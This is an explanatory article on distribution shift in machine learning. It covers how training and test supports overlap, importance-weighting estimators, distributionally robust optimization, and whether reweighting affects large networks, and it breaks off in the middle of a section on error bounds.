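# Distribution shift and the overlap between training and test supports

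## Supports and the ways two of them can relate

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a model may be trained to find tumours in tissue slides from a few hospitals and then used on slides from others. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with such shifts, and models trained by standard methods performed markedly worse on the shifted data in all ten. They chose the datasets partly because performance dropped, and they also list shifts that did not reduce performance.

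The support of a distribution is the set of cases it can produce. Between training and use, the same cases may come up in different proportions, or some cases may come up in only one of the two settings. If the training support contains every case the model will be used on, the training data can provide evidence about all of them, though more about some than others. More training data of the same kind adds no information about cases outside that support, so learning about them requires data from elsewhere or an assumption. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) sorts shifts into four types by how the training and test supports relate.

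### Densities, losses and ratios

A supervised learner trains on pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its label, such as "cat". A distribution assigns probabilities to such pairs. The training data come from the training distribution, and the data the model will be used on come from the test distribution.

Inputs often vary continuously, in which case any single value has probability zero. Statisticians therefore use a density, a curve for which the area under it over a region is the probability of that region. The uniform distribution on the interval [0,2] spreads its probability evenly, so its density is 1/2 between 0 and 2 and zero elsewhere. The probability of a value between 0 and 0.5 is the width times the height, 0.5 × 1/2 = 1/4.

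The training support S_tr is the set of pairs (x, y) where the training density p_tr(x, y) is positive, and the test support S_te is the set where the test density p_te(x, y) is positive. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) instead uses a definition from topology, in which a point belongs to the support if every open region around it, however small, has positive probability. For intervals, the two definitions can differ only at the endpoints.

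A loss measures how bad a prediction is, for example 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model f is its average loss over the test distribution, R(f) = E_te[ℓ(f(x), y)], where ℓ is the loss and E_te is that average. With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the model's error rate on the test distribution.

The goal is low risk on the test distribution, but most of the available data comes from the training distribution, so an average over that data weights cases in the wrong proportions. The density ratio, w(x, y) = p_te(x, y) / p_tr(x, y), measures the mismatch at each pair (x, y). A ratio of 3 means that the test density at that pair is three times the training density. The ratio is undefined where the training density is zero and the test density is positive, because it would require division by zero.

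Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of labels given an input stays the same. For example, night-time photographs may become more common, but a picture of a cat is still labelled "cat". The label terms in the ratio therefore cancel, and it depends on the input alone, w(x) = p_te(x) / p_tr(x). Sugiyama (2021), in *Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*, cites Shimodaira (2000) for covariate shift and lists other settings, such as class-prior shift, in which the label frequencies change. Joint shift is the most general setting, in which the distribution of input-label pairs can change in any way.

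That definition has a problem when the supports differ because, as Chen and Xia point out, the training distribution determines the probability of a label given an input only at inputs it can produce. At other inputs, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so any value is equally valid. Assuming covariate shift at an input outside the training support therefore means assuming something about the world that no training example could contradict.

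### Four cases and a fifth

Two yes-or-no questions settle the case: whether the test distribution produces anything that the training distribution cannot, and whether the training distribution produces anything that the test distribution cannot. In the set notation of Fang and colleagues, where A ∖ B means the members of A that are not in B and ∅ is the empty set, the answers give:

- exact match: S_tr = S_te
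- wider training: S_tr ⊃ S_te, and S_tr ∖ S_te ≠ ∅
- wider test: S_tr ⊂ S_te, and S_te ∖ S_tr ≠ ∅
- partial overlap: S_tr ∩ S_te, S_tr ∖ S_te and S_te ∖ S_tr are all non-empty

They count two supports as different only if the difference has positive probability. For example, if the training inputs are uniform on [0,2] but never equal 1, a test distribution on all of [0,2] still counts as an exact match, because a test input has probability zero of being exactly 1.

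Disjoint supports, where S_tr ∩ S_te = ∅, are a fifth relation, because even partial overlap requires some shared cases. Partial overlap approaches this limit as the shared cases dwindle. By the reasoning behind the proviso, [0,1] and [1,2] are disjoint for practical purposes even though both contain the point 1.

The covered part is S_te ∩ S_tr, the test cases that the training distribution can also produce. The uncovered part is S_te ∖ S_tr, and the surplus part is S_tr ∖ S_te. The covered fraction, c, is the share of test probability that falls in the covered part.

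Uniform distributions on intervals illustrate all of this with little arithmetic. Every distribution in the table is uniform except the test distribution in the first row. A round bracket means the interval excludes the endpoint next to it.

| Case | Training inputs | Test inputs | Density ratio w | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | [0,2] | [0,2], with 3/4 of the probability on [0,1] | 3/2 on [0,1]; 1/2 on (1,2] | 1 |
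| Wider training | [0,2] | [0,1] | 2 on [0,1]; 0 on (1,2] | 1 |
| Wider test | [0,1] | [0,2] | 1/2 on [0,1]; undefined on (1,2] | 1/2 |
| Partial overlap | [0,2] | [1,3] | 0 on [0,1); 1 on [1,2]; undefined on (2,3] | 1/2 |
| Disjoint | [0,1] | [2,3] | 0 on [0,1]; undefined on [2,3] | 0 |

In the partial-overlap row, both densities equal 1/2 where they overlap, from 1 to 2, so their ratio is 1 and no correction is needed there. However, half of the test inputs fall between 2 and 3, where there are no training data, and half of the training inputs fall between 0 and 1, where the model never has to predict.

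*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) describes a classifier of cats and dogs whose training photographs show 90% of the cats indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. If the proportions are reversed at test time, all four combinations of animal and setting still occur in both the training and test data, so the supports match exactly. A model that relied on the background would still perform badly, so matching supports don't guarantee good performance.

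A medical study gives an example of wider training support. In *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2026) fit a model to 750 patients who had conventional photon radiotherapy. They use it to predict how 93 later patients, who had proton therapy, would have fared with photons. The setting is real, but the data are synthetic. Clinicians had selected the 93 for a large expected benefit, so they are a narrower group than the 750. The training support is wider provided that every combination of characteristics among the 93 can also occur among the earlier patients. In causal inference, this sort of coverage is called positivity, and it is one of the study's five conditions for a valid estimate.

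The wider test case arises when a class has subclasses that appear in the test data but not in the training data. In one experiment by Fang and colleagues, the class "large carnivores" contains only bears and leopards in training, but also includes lions, tigers and wolves at test time. If the five animals are equally common at test time, c is 2/5.

For partial overlap, the same researchers train a model to tell odd digits from even ones on handwritten 0s to 3s and test it on 2s to 9s. The 2s and 3s are covered, the 0s and 1s are surplus, and c is about 1/4. Street photographs taken far enough apart in time also overlap partially. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, mention new car models as objects that can suddenly appear after training. Over twenty years, many old models also leave the roads.

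In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) deliberately built tasks with disjoint supports, such as recognising Dalmatians as dogs after training only on poodles and terriers. People doing these tasks lost only a little accuracy on the unfamiliar subclasses. A learner can evidently succeed despite disjoint supports when it brings knowledge from outside the training data.

Fang and colleagues say that wider test and partial overlap are now the more common cases because of biases in data collection, but they give no count. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remark that natural shifts without any novel inputs are hard to find, which gives the claim some support.

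Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead divide shifts into two categories, in-support shifts, which include exact match and wider training, and out-of-support shifts, which include everything else. This division ignores the surplus part, as does the "shift intensity" of Friedman and Chowers, which is one minus the fraction of the test support shared with the training support. The intensity is 0 for wider training in the table and 1/2 for both wider test and partial overlap. As Friedman and Chowers acknowledge, it also depends on the size of regions, not their probability. If the test distribution in the wider-test row put 90% of its probability on [0,1], c would rise to 0.9 while the intensity stayed at 1/2.

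*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates "diversity shift", which comes from features that only one of the two distributions can produce, from "correlation shift", which comes from features that both can produce but whose relation to the label changes. Its measure of diversity shift is half the total difference in density over the unshared region. For the intervals, this gives 1/2 for partial overlap and 1/4 for both wider training and wider test. The four-case scheme distinguishes the two cases that score 1/4. Wider training is much better for a learner, because surplus training data does little harm, while test inputs that training doesn't cover can do a great deal.

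### Inputs, labels and pairs

Fang and colleagues define support over input-label pairs, whereas much of the literature on covariate shift considers only inputs. This choice can determine whether the training and test supports match or are disjoint. Suppose the inputs are uniform on [0,2] in both training and test. In training, the label is 1 for inputs above 1 and 0 for the rest, and at test time the rule is reversed. The input supports match, and so do the label supports, since both labels occur in training and test. But the pair supports are disjoint, because a pair such as (1.5, 1) can occur only in training and (1.5, 0) only at test time. A density ratio computed from the inputs alone would be 1 everywhere and would not reveal the shift.

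Small changes in the labels can also move a problem from one case to another. If a random tenth of the training labels are wrong, every pair becomes possible in training, and the problem changes from disjoint pair supports to wider training, with a ratio of 10 on the pairs that were missing. A less drastic change of rule gives partial overlap. If a clinic raises a diagnostic threshold from 1 to 1.2 on this scale, the labels change for the tenth of patients who lie in between, so c is 0.9 for pairs even though the inputs match exactly.

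None of this can happen under covariate shift. Any input that both distributions produce has the same possible labels in both, so the pair supports relate in the same way as the input supports. Under joint shift, the two relations can differ. Fang and colleagues, whose method looks for changes in the input support, judge that the pair support very rarely changes alone. That seems reasonable for photographs of animals but less safe where people revise the labelling rule, as the clinic does. One can also compare the label sets by themselves, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists open-set, partial and universal domain adaptation as problems of that kind.

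### The choice of representation

Whether two supports overlap also depends on how one describes the data. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give an example on a square whose two coordinates each run from −1 to 1. The training inputs fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters and the test inputs fill the other two, so the supports are disjoint. If one keeps only either coordinate, the two input distributions become identical, both uniform on [−1,1].

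The matching supports are useful for only one of the two coordinates. In the example, the label is 1 in the upper half of the square and 0 in the lower half, so the vertical coordinate predicts it perfectly in both training and test. The horizontal coordinate also predicts it perfectly in training, where label 1 goes with the left, but at test time label 1 goes with the right. If the horizontal coordinate is the only input, the input supports match exactly but the pair supports are disjoint, as with the reversed labels above. Covariate shift holds for the full inputs but not once the vertical coordinate is dropped.

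Dropping information from the inputs cannot lower the covered fraction, because inputs that match in full also match in part. Adding information cannot raise it, and often lowers it quickly. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) reports tests of a transformer, a common type of neural network, on random functions built from lists of coefficients. The coefficients were uniform on [−1,1] in training and on [0,2] in some tests. For a single coefficient, the supports partially overlap, with c = 1/2. A function with ten independent coefficients is covered only if all ten fall between 0 and 1, which happens about once in a thousand draws.

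D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) argue in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that the more characteristics an analyst records about treated and untreated patients, the closer those characteristics come to revealing which group a patient belongs to. Similarly, the training and test hospitals in WILDS are disjoint when identified by name, but their slides may look much alike without the names.

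### Distributions without edges

Many distributions, unlike intervals, have no clear ends. The density of a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, falls off quickly away from its centre but never reaches zero. Any two Gaussians on a line therefore have the same support, however far apart their centres are, though in practice samples from them may not overlap. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) uses two Gaussians in the plane, centred at (0,0) and (3,3), to illustrate mismatched supports, although by the strict definition their supports are the same. Even with matching supports, the density ratio takes arbitrarily extreme values far from the centres, as D'Amour and colleagues note.

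Researchers who work with real data tend to use a looser definition. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count an input as in-support if one could "reasonably" sample it from the training distribution. Friedman and Chowers are more exact and treat the support as the set that holds 99% of the distribution's probability.

The 99% rule changes how two bell curves are classified. If a bell curve has standard deviation 1, its central 99% extends about 2.58 to either side of the centre. With the training centre at 0 and the test centre at 3, the formal exact match becomes partial overlap, with c at roughly one third. With the test centre at 6, the supports are disjoint. However, the cut-off is a convention, and a stricter one can change the classification. At 99.9%, each interval extends about 3.29 from its centre, so the two disjoint supports overlap again. An analyst who has only samples must also estimate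 the intervals.

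## Reweighting training data that cover the test data

If the training data contain every kind of case that the test data do, but in the wrong proportions, a learner can correct the proportions by counting some training examples more heavily. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each training example by a weight, usually the density ratio w, before averaging. Much of the literature calls this importance weighting.

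### The reweighting identity

The justification is a short calculation. For any model f, the average weighted loss over the training distribution is

E_tr[w ℓ] = ∫ over S_tr of (p_te / p_tr) · ℓ · p_tr = ∫ over S_tr of p_te · ℓ

where the integral also sums over the possible labels. The training density cancels because it is positive everywhere in S_tr. The risk is almost the same integral, but over the test support:

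R(f) = ∫ over S_te of p_te · ℓ

Fang and colleagues prove that the reweighted training risk equals the test risk both when the training and test supports match exactly and when the training support is wider. In the first case, both risks are integrals over the same set. In the second, the training support S_tr also includes a region outside the test support, but the test density is zero there, so that region adds nothing to the integral.

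Coverage matters only in the step where one region replaces the other. The weights don't depend on it, since w is well defined at every training example whatever the test distribution. If some test cases lay outside S_tr, the weighted average would omit them, and nothing in the calculation would indicate the omission.

To illustrate the identity with the interval example, suppose the training inputs are uniform on [0,2] and a model's loss is 0.1 on [0,1] and 0.3 on (1,2]. Its unweighted average training loss is 0.2. In the exact-match row of the earlier table, three quarters of the test inputs fall in [0,1], so the test risk is 3/4 × 0.1 + 1/4 × 0.3 = 0.15. Weighting the training losses by 3/2 on [0,1] and 1/2 on (1,2] gives the same value, since 1/2 × 3/2 × 0.1 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.15. In the wider-training row, all test inputs fall in [0,1], so the test risk is 0.1. The weights are then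 2 and 0, and 1/2 × 2 × 0.1 + 1/2 × 0 × 0.3 = 0.1. The surplus training examples between 1 and 2 have weight zero, so they don't contribute to the weighted average.

Weights can also change which model training produces. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, mention the case of a straight line fitted to data from a higher-order polynomial. Let the label be y = x², with training inputs uniform on [0,2]. The line with the smallest average squared error is 2x − 2/3. If the test inputs are uniform on [0,1], weighted training instead gives x − 1/6, and the average squared error on the test distribution falls from 4/45 to 1/180, a factor of 16. The weights matter here because no line fits x² on the whole interval, so the best line depends on which inputs count most. A quadratic model could fit the labels perfectly on the whole interval, so weighting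 would make no difference.

Statisticians had used such ratios since the 1950s to estimate averages under one distribution from samples of another. Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift*, credit Shimodaira (2000) with bringing the idea to covariate shift. Shimodaira also showed that ordinary unweighted fitting is already optimal for large samples if the model is well specified, meaning that it can represent the true relation between inputs and labels (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*). Weighting helps when the model is misspecified, like the straight line. In that case, weighted training is consistent but ordinary training is not (Sugiyama, 2023, *Importance-Weighting Approach to Distribution Shift Adaptation*). Consistent training approaches the best model of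 its kind for the test distribution as the amount of data grows. With limited data, a few very large weights can make the result unstable.

### Estimating the weights

In practice, the learner has only samples from the two distributions and doesn't know either density. Unlabelled test inputs are enough to estimate the ratio under covariate shift, but under joint shift the learner also needs labels for some test cases, usually a small validation set from the test distribution. The standard methods estimate the ratio directly instead of estimating each density and dividing, because where the training density is low, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in the ratio.

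To compare them, suppose there are 100 training inputs, 50 in each half of [0,2], and 40 test inputs, 30 of them in [0,1]. These proportions are the same as in the exact-match row, so a good method should return weights near 3/2 for training inputs in [0,1] and near 1/2 for the rest.

Kernel mean matching gives each training example its own weight and makes the weighted training sample resemble the test sample on average. It relies on a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two cases, typically falling from 1 towards 0 as they move apart. The steps are:

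1. Compute the matrix K of similarities between every two training examples.
2. For each training example i, compute κ_i, its average similarity to the test sample multiplied by the number of training examples.
3. Find the weights that minimise wᵀKw − 2κᵀw, with every weight between 0 and an upper limit B and the average weight close to 1.

The first term of the objective keeps weight from concentrating on training examples that resemble one another, and the second increases the weight on training examples that resemble the test sample. If the kernel is 1 for two inputs in the same half of the interval and 0 otherwise, minimizing the objective gives the left half a total weight of 75 and the right half 25. Each half has 50 training inputs, so sharing its weight equally gives each input a weight of 3/2 on the left and 1/2 on the right.

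KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, fits a formula for the ratio instead of separate weights. The formula is g(z) = Σ β_l ψ_l(z), where the functions ψ_l are usually Gaussian bumps centred on test examples and the coefficients β_l cannot be negative. KLIEP chooses the coefficients that maximise the average of log g over the test sample, while keeping the average of g over the training sample at 1. Without that constraint, g could grow without limit. Maximising the average of log g is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between the test density and g times the training density. With one flat function for each half of the interval, KLIEP maximises 3/4 log β₁ + 1/4 log β₂ subject to (β₁ + β₂)/2 = 1. The solution is again 3/2 and 1/2.

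Least-squares importance fitting uses the same kind of formula but minimises the squared difference between g and the true ratio. That sounds impossible when the true ratio is unknown. Expanding the square gives

1/2 E_tr[(w − g)²] = 1/2 E_tr[g²] − E_tr[w g] + constant

and by the reweighting identity, E_tr[w g] equals E_te[g], an average the test sample can supply. The constant doesn't depend on g. In the example, the method minimises 1/4 β₁² + 1/4 β₂² − 3/4 β₁ − 1/4 β₂, which also gives 3/2 and 1/2. In practice, a small penalty on the coefficients keeps them from fitting noise.

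A ratio can be extremely large where training examples are rare. The relative density ratio limits this by mixing some of the test density into the denominator:

w_α = p_te / (α p_te + (1 − α) p_tr)

With α = 0 this is the ordinary ratio, and for any larger α it never exceeds 1/α. The same least-squares method can estimate it, with a mixture of the two samples in place of the training sample. However, weighting by this ratio makes the risk estimate biased. With α = 1/2, the weights in the example become 6/5 and 2/3. Rescaled to average 1, these weights give an estimated risk of about 0.171 for the model above, between the unweighted estimate of 0.2 and the true risk of 0.15.

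Lang and colleagues propose a simpler estimator that needs no kernel or formula. It divides the total weight equally among the test inputs and adds each share to the nearest training input, so each share in the example would be 100/40 = 2.5. They show that these weights minimise the Wasserstein distance between the test sample and the weighted training sample, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Two finite samples of continuous inputs almost never share a point, which makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them useless, but the Wasserstein distance still works. Their guarantees assume that the training support contains the test support, but the procedure would still match a test input far outside the training support to the nearest training input.

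### Weights for deep networks

All these estimators depend on a sensible measure of similarity. Comparing two photographs pixel by pixel reveals little about whether their content is alike. A trained classifier computes better features in its inner layers, but the weights were supposed to help train that classifier. Fang, Lu and colleagues call this a circular dependency in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (2020). The obvious solution, which they call static weighting, is to train a network without weights, use its features to estimate the weights once, and then train again. Its weakness is that the first network has already learned the bias of the training data.

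Their alternative, dynamic importance weighting, updates the weights and the network together. All weights start at 1. Training then repeats the following steps on small batches of data:

1. Run the current network on a batch of training examples and a batch of validation examples from the test distribution.
2. Record the loss on each example.
3. Use kernel mean matching to find weights that make the training losses resemble the validation losses.
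4. Hold the weights fixed and update the network on the weighted training losses.

A second version matches hidden-layer outputs separately within each class, then multiplies the resulting weights by the ratio of class frequencies. Fang and colleagues prove that transforming the data leaves the density ratio unchanged if the transformation is invertible. Mapping a picture to its loss is not invertible, since very different pictures can have the same loss. The version that matches losses is therefore meant only to make the weighted training loss track the validation loss at the network's current state. Many sets of weights can do that, including ones far from the true density ratio.

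In their main experiments, they corrupted training labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they replaced 40% of the training labels with random other classes and kept 1,000 correctly labelled images for validation. This is a wider-training problem, because the mislabelled pairs can occur only in training. The true ratio is 1/0.6, about 1.67, for a correctly labelled pair and zero for a mislabelled one. Kernel mean matching on the raw images reached a test accuracy of 44%. Static weighting reached 66% with hidden-layer features and 76% with losses, and the recommended dynamic version reached 80%. Most of the improvement in this case came from using a network's outputs instead of the raw images, and updating them during training added a few points.

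The results were much closer when only the class frequencies changed. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, Fang and colleagues gave two of the ten classes a hundredth as many training examples as the others and tested on equal numbers of each. Accuracy was 83.5% without weights, 84.0% with dynamic weights and 83.3% with the true weights, varying by one or two points between runs. Knowing the exact density ratio did not help at this imbalance, but at 200 to 1 the true weights raised accuracy by about one point over no weights.

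Dynamic weighting was also slow, since it solved an optimisation problem exactly for every batch. In *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead make a few small corrections, usually just one, to each example's previous weight. After each correction, the method moves the weights to the nearest values that satisfy the constraints. They argue that solving the problem exactly would be wasted effort because the next update of the network changes the losses. The method can also use KLIEP, least-squares fitting or the Wasserstein distance in place of kernel mean matching.

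ImageNet-1K has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In a test with 40% of the labels wrong, one pass through the data took 20,499 seconds with the older method and about 981 with the new one. Unweighted training took 747 seconds. The older method was timed over only four passes because running it to the end required too much computation. Part of the saving came from ordinary engineering. In a profile of ten training steps, main-processor time fell from 76 to 23 seconds once the program stopped rebuilding its validation data loader at every step. The new way of updating weights cut it to 7.5 seconds, and moving that work to the graphics processor cut it to 3.4.

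Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 57.7% without weights to 65.9% with the KLIEP version. Training on the 20,000 clean validation images alone gave 11.6%, so the badly labelled data still helped. The accelerated method also needed fewer clean examples. With only ten validation images on CIFAR-10, the KLIEP version reached 86% and the older method 61%. The choice of estimator mattered on harder data such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, where least-squares fitting did much worse. All of these tests involve wrong labels or altered class frequencies, shifts in which the training data still cover the test data.

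### Reweighting against an adversary

A learner without any sample from the test distribution cannot estimate a density ratio. Distributionally robust optimization prepares for the worst case instead, by minimising the largest risk over a set of possible test distributions. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, define one common form as

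R_ρ(f) = sup { E_Q[ℓ] : Q ≪ P, D(Q ‖ P) ≤ ρ }

Here P is the training distribution, D is a divergence, ρ is the radius of the "ball" of distributions, and sup means the least upper bound. The condition Q ≪ P means that Q gives zero probability to anything that has zero probability under P. Every Q in the ball therefore has a density ratio q/p, and the reweighting identity gives E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[(q/p) ℓ]. The learner still reweights training data, but an imaginary adversary picks the weights to maximize the loss.

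The earlier model has loss 0.1 on [0,1] and 0.3 on (1,2]. If we measure divergence by the average of (q/p − 1)² and set the radius to 1/4, the adversary maximises the risk by choosing a weight of 1/2 on the left half and 3/2 on the right, which gives a worst-case risk of 0.25. The test distribution in the exact-match row lies in the same ball but puts more weight on the left half, so its risk is only 0.15. The worst-case risk is an upper bound for every distribution in the ball, and here it overestimates the test risk by 0.10.

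Group-based methods limit the adversary to choosing among K known groups, such as hospitals or combinations of animal and background. They minimise the worst-group risk:

R_max(f) = max over k of E_P[ℓ | example in group k]

If the distribution within each group stays the same, mixing the groups in new proportions cannot raise the test risk above this maximum. Group DRO, the best-known algorithm, multiplies each group's weight by exp(ν × its current loss) after every step and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the groups are the two halves of the interval and start with equal weight, one step with ν = 5 changes the weights to about 0.27 and 0.73.

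An example can also have high loss because its label is wrong. Fang and colleagues point out that worst-case training is more sensitive to outliers and noisy labels than ordinary reweighting. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, reweighting with validation data lowered the weights of mislabelled images, whereas worst-case training without such data would tend to raise them.

However large the radius, a divergence ball contains only distributions inside the training support, and the same is true of mixtures of training groups. A Wasserstein ball has no such limit, because the adversary may move probability to new places:

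R_W(f) = sup { E_Q[ℓ] : W(Q, P) ≤ ρ }, where W(Q, P) = min over Γ of E_Γ[‖u − v‖]

Each Γ is a plan for moving probability that pairs points u drawn from Q with points v drawn from P. W is the smallest average distance between paired points under any such plan. In the partial-overlap row of the table, shifting every training input on [0,2] to the right by 1 produces the test distribution on [1,3]. A Wasserstein ball of radius 1 therefore contains that distribution, but no divergence ball does.

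This approach requires an assumption about how much the loss changes with distance. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the risk anywhere in the ball is at most the training average plus L × ρ. A model with an average training loss of 0.2 and L = 0.1 would then have a risk of at most 0.3 on [1,3]. But the training data can't confirm that L is 0.1, because the loss beyond 2 depends on labels they don't contain. Someone must also choose how to measure distance, and for photographs a small distance in pixels need not mean a small change in content.

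### Whether weights matter in large networks

The straight line in the earlier example had to make errors somewhere, but large neural networks often have enough parameters to fit every training label. These overparameterized networks can bring the loss on every training example close to zero, and it stays close to zero whatever weight multiplies it. Byrd and Lipton asked whether weights still had any effect on such networks.

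They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, with relative class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the predictions. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that shared the same weights but started from different random values. The comparison is a little uneven because the first figure uses a majority vote over nine starting points for each weighting, which removes some random disagreement.

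The effect of the weights also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Practitioners usually stop such training after three or four passes, but the predictions under extreme weights took over 100 to settle. Deliberately mislabelling 5% of the cat and dog images didn't restore the effect, which counters the objection that the weights were irrelevant only because the true classes were perfectly separable. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same difference between L2 and dropout on CIFAR-10.

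The effect of the weights fades because of the shape of the usual loss functions. When the model classifies an example correctly with margin z, its score's distance from the boundary, the cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−z). Multiplying by a weight w gives e^(−(z − ln w)), the same as reducing the margin by ln w. Even a weight of 256 reduces it by only about 5.5. Training keeps increasing the margins without limit, so a fixed reduction eventually stops mattering. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) shows formally that, for a linear classifier on separable data, training with any positive weights approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which depends only on where the examples lie.

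Zhai and colleagues extended the argument to weights that change during training, which covers most forms of distributionally robust optimization. In linear regression, every update adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, whatever the weights. If there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one solution reachable by such updates fits all the labels, so weighted and unweighted training from the same starting point end at the same model. They tested this by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. Unweighted training, fixed weights and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

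They proved similarly that, for very wide networks trained on squared loss, the difference between weighted and unweighted predictions shrinks to zero as the width grows. With an L2 penalty, weighting can change the predictions substantially only if the penalty is strong enough to keep the network from fitting the training data well. If the training loss can still fall below ε, the weighted predictions differ from the unweighted ones by at most order √ε. The researchers acknowledge that these results assume unlimited training time and extremely wide networks, whose behaviour may not carry over to ordinary ones.

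Wang and colleagues replied that the loss causes the problem, not the size of the network. They replaced its exponential tail with a polynomial one, such as 1/z for large margins z. A weight w turns this into w/z, which is equivalent to dividing the margin by w, and that effect doesn't fade as margins grow. They proved that the final linear classifier then depends on the weights. For a problem with two clusters of data and unequal class sizes, they also proved that the widest-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8, whereas their classifier's error approaches zero with enough data. On imbalanced image data, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. Their proof sets the weight of the smaller class near the cube of the usual ratio, so although the density ratio is the right weight for estimating the risk, a different weight is better here for training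 a model that fits all the training data.

Another option is to stop training before the effect of reweighting fades. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that plain Group DRO fails in large networks because a model that fits every training example already has a low training loss in every group. Adding a strong L2 penalty or stopping early improved accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. Zhai and colleagues doubt that this works in general. They cite broader benchmarks, including WILDS, on which such methods did not significantly beat unweighted training even with early stopping.

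*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains why the timing matters. The paper describes a small network trained on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to separate the two large classes from each other by step 40, the large classes from the small by step 150, and the two small classes from each other only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all the classes by step 70. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, unweighted training learns the distinction between small classes later by a factor that grows with the square root of the imbalance. Suitable weights remove this delay but don't change where training ends up. Weights can also matter when only a small part of a network is left to train. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies retraining only the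 last layer, which has too few parameters to fit every example, so the model must again make errors somewhere.

The proofs that weights have no final effect require every weight to be positive. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026), which extends the widest-margin result to another class of networks, states the same condition. A weight of zero removes an example, and the remaining examples may have a different widest-margin boundary. When the training data cover more than the test data, the surplus examples have a true weight of zero, so these results do not apply to them. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, deleting some examples of one class changed the network's predictions, but downweighting them did not. The difference between zero and positive weights may also help explain why dynamic weighting gained so much when the labels were wrong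 and so little when only the class frequencies changed. The ideal weight of a mislabelled image is zero, whereas every image in a rare or common class keeps a positive weight.

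## Coverage that exists but is thin

Reweighting requires the training support to contain the test support, but this does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the test risk. The reweighting identity holds for an average over the whole training distribution, and a learner has only a sample. If part of the test support is rare in training, the weighted sample average can be far from the test risk even when the supports match exactly.

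Suppose 99% of training inputs fall in [0,1] and 1% in (1,2], spread evenly within each interval, while test inputs are uniform on [0,2]. The covered fraction c is 1. The density ratio is 0.5/0.99, about 0.505, on [0,1] and 0.5/0.01 = 50 on (1,2]. A sample of 1,000 training examples contains only about 10 from (1,2], where half of the test inputs fall.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted sample:

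n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The formula for n_eff comes from the variance of a weighted average. If the losses are independent with the same variance σ², an average with weights w_i / Σ w_i has variance σ² Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)². An ordinary average of n losses has variance σ²/n, and the two variances are equal when n = n_eff.

In the example, the weights add up to 990 × 0.505 + 10 × 50 = 1,000, and their squares add up to about 25,250. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000,000 / 25,250, or about 40. The reduction in sample size was much smaller in the earlier table. A sample of 1,000 would have an effective size of 800 in the exact-match row and 500 in the wider-training row, where half the examples have weight zero.

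The earlier model, with loss 0.1 on the left half and 0.3 on the right, has a test risk of 0.2 here. The number of right-half examples typically varies by about 3 from one sample to the next. With 7 of them, the weighted estimate of this risk is about 0.155, and with 13 it is about 0.245.

A high effective sample size doesn't prove that coverage is good. With 100 training examples, there is a 37% chance that none falls in the right half. Every weight would then be 0.505 and the effective sample size would be 100, the maximum, even though the sample misses half of the test distribution. If the true weights were known, their average of 0.505 instead of 1 would reveal the gap. This check can fail with estimated weights, because kernel mean matching and KLIEP both keep the average at or near 1.

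### Error bounds for weighted estimates

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, worked out how far the weighted estimate can stray from the risk when the weights are known and losses lie between 0 and 1. Let R̂_w(f) be the weighted average loss of a fixed model f on m training examples, and let B be the largest value of the density ratio. With probability at least 1 − δ,

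|R(f) − R̂_w(f)| ≤ B √( log(2/δ) / 2m )

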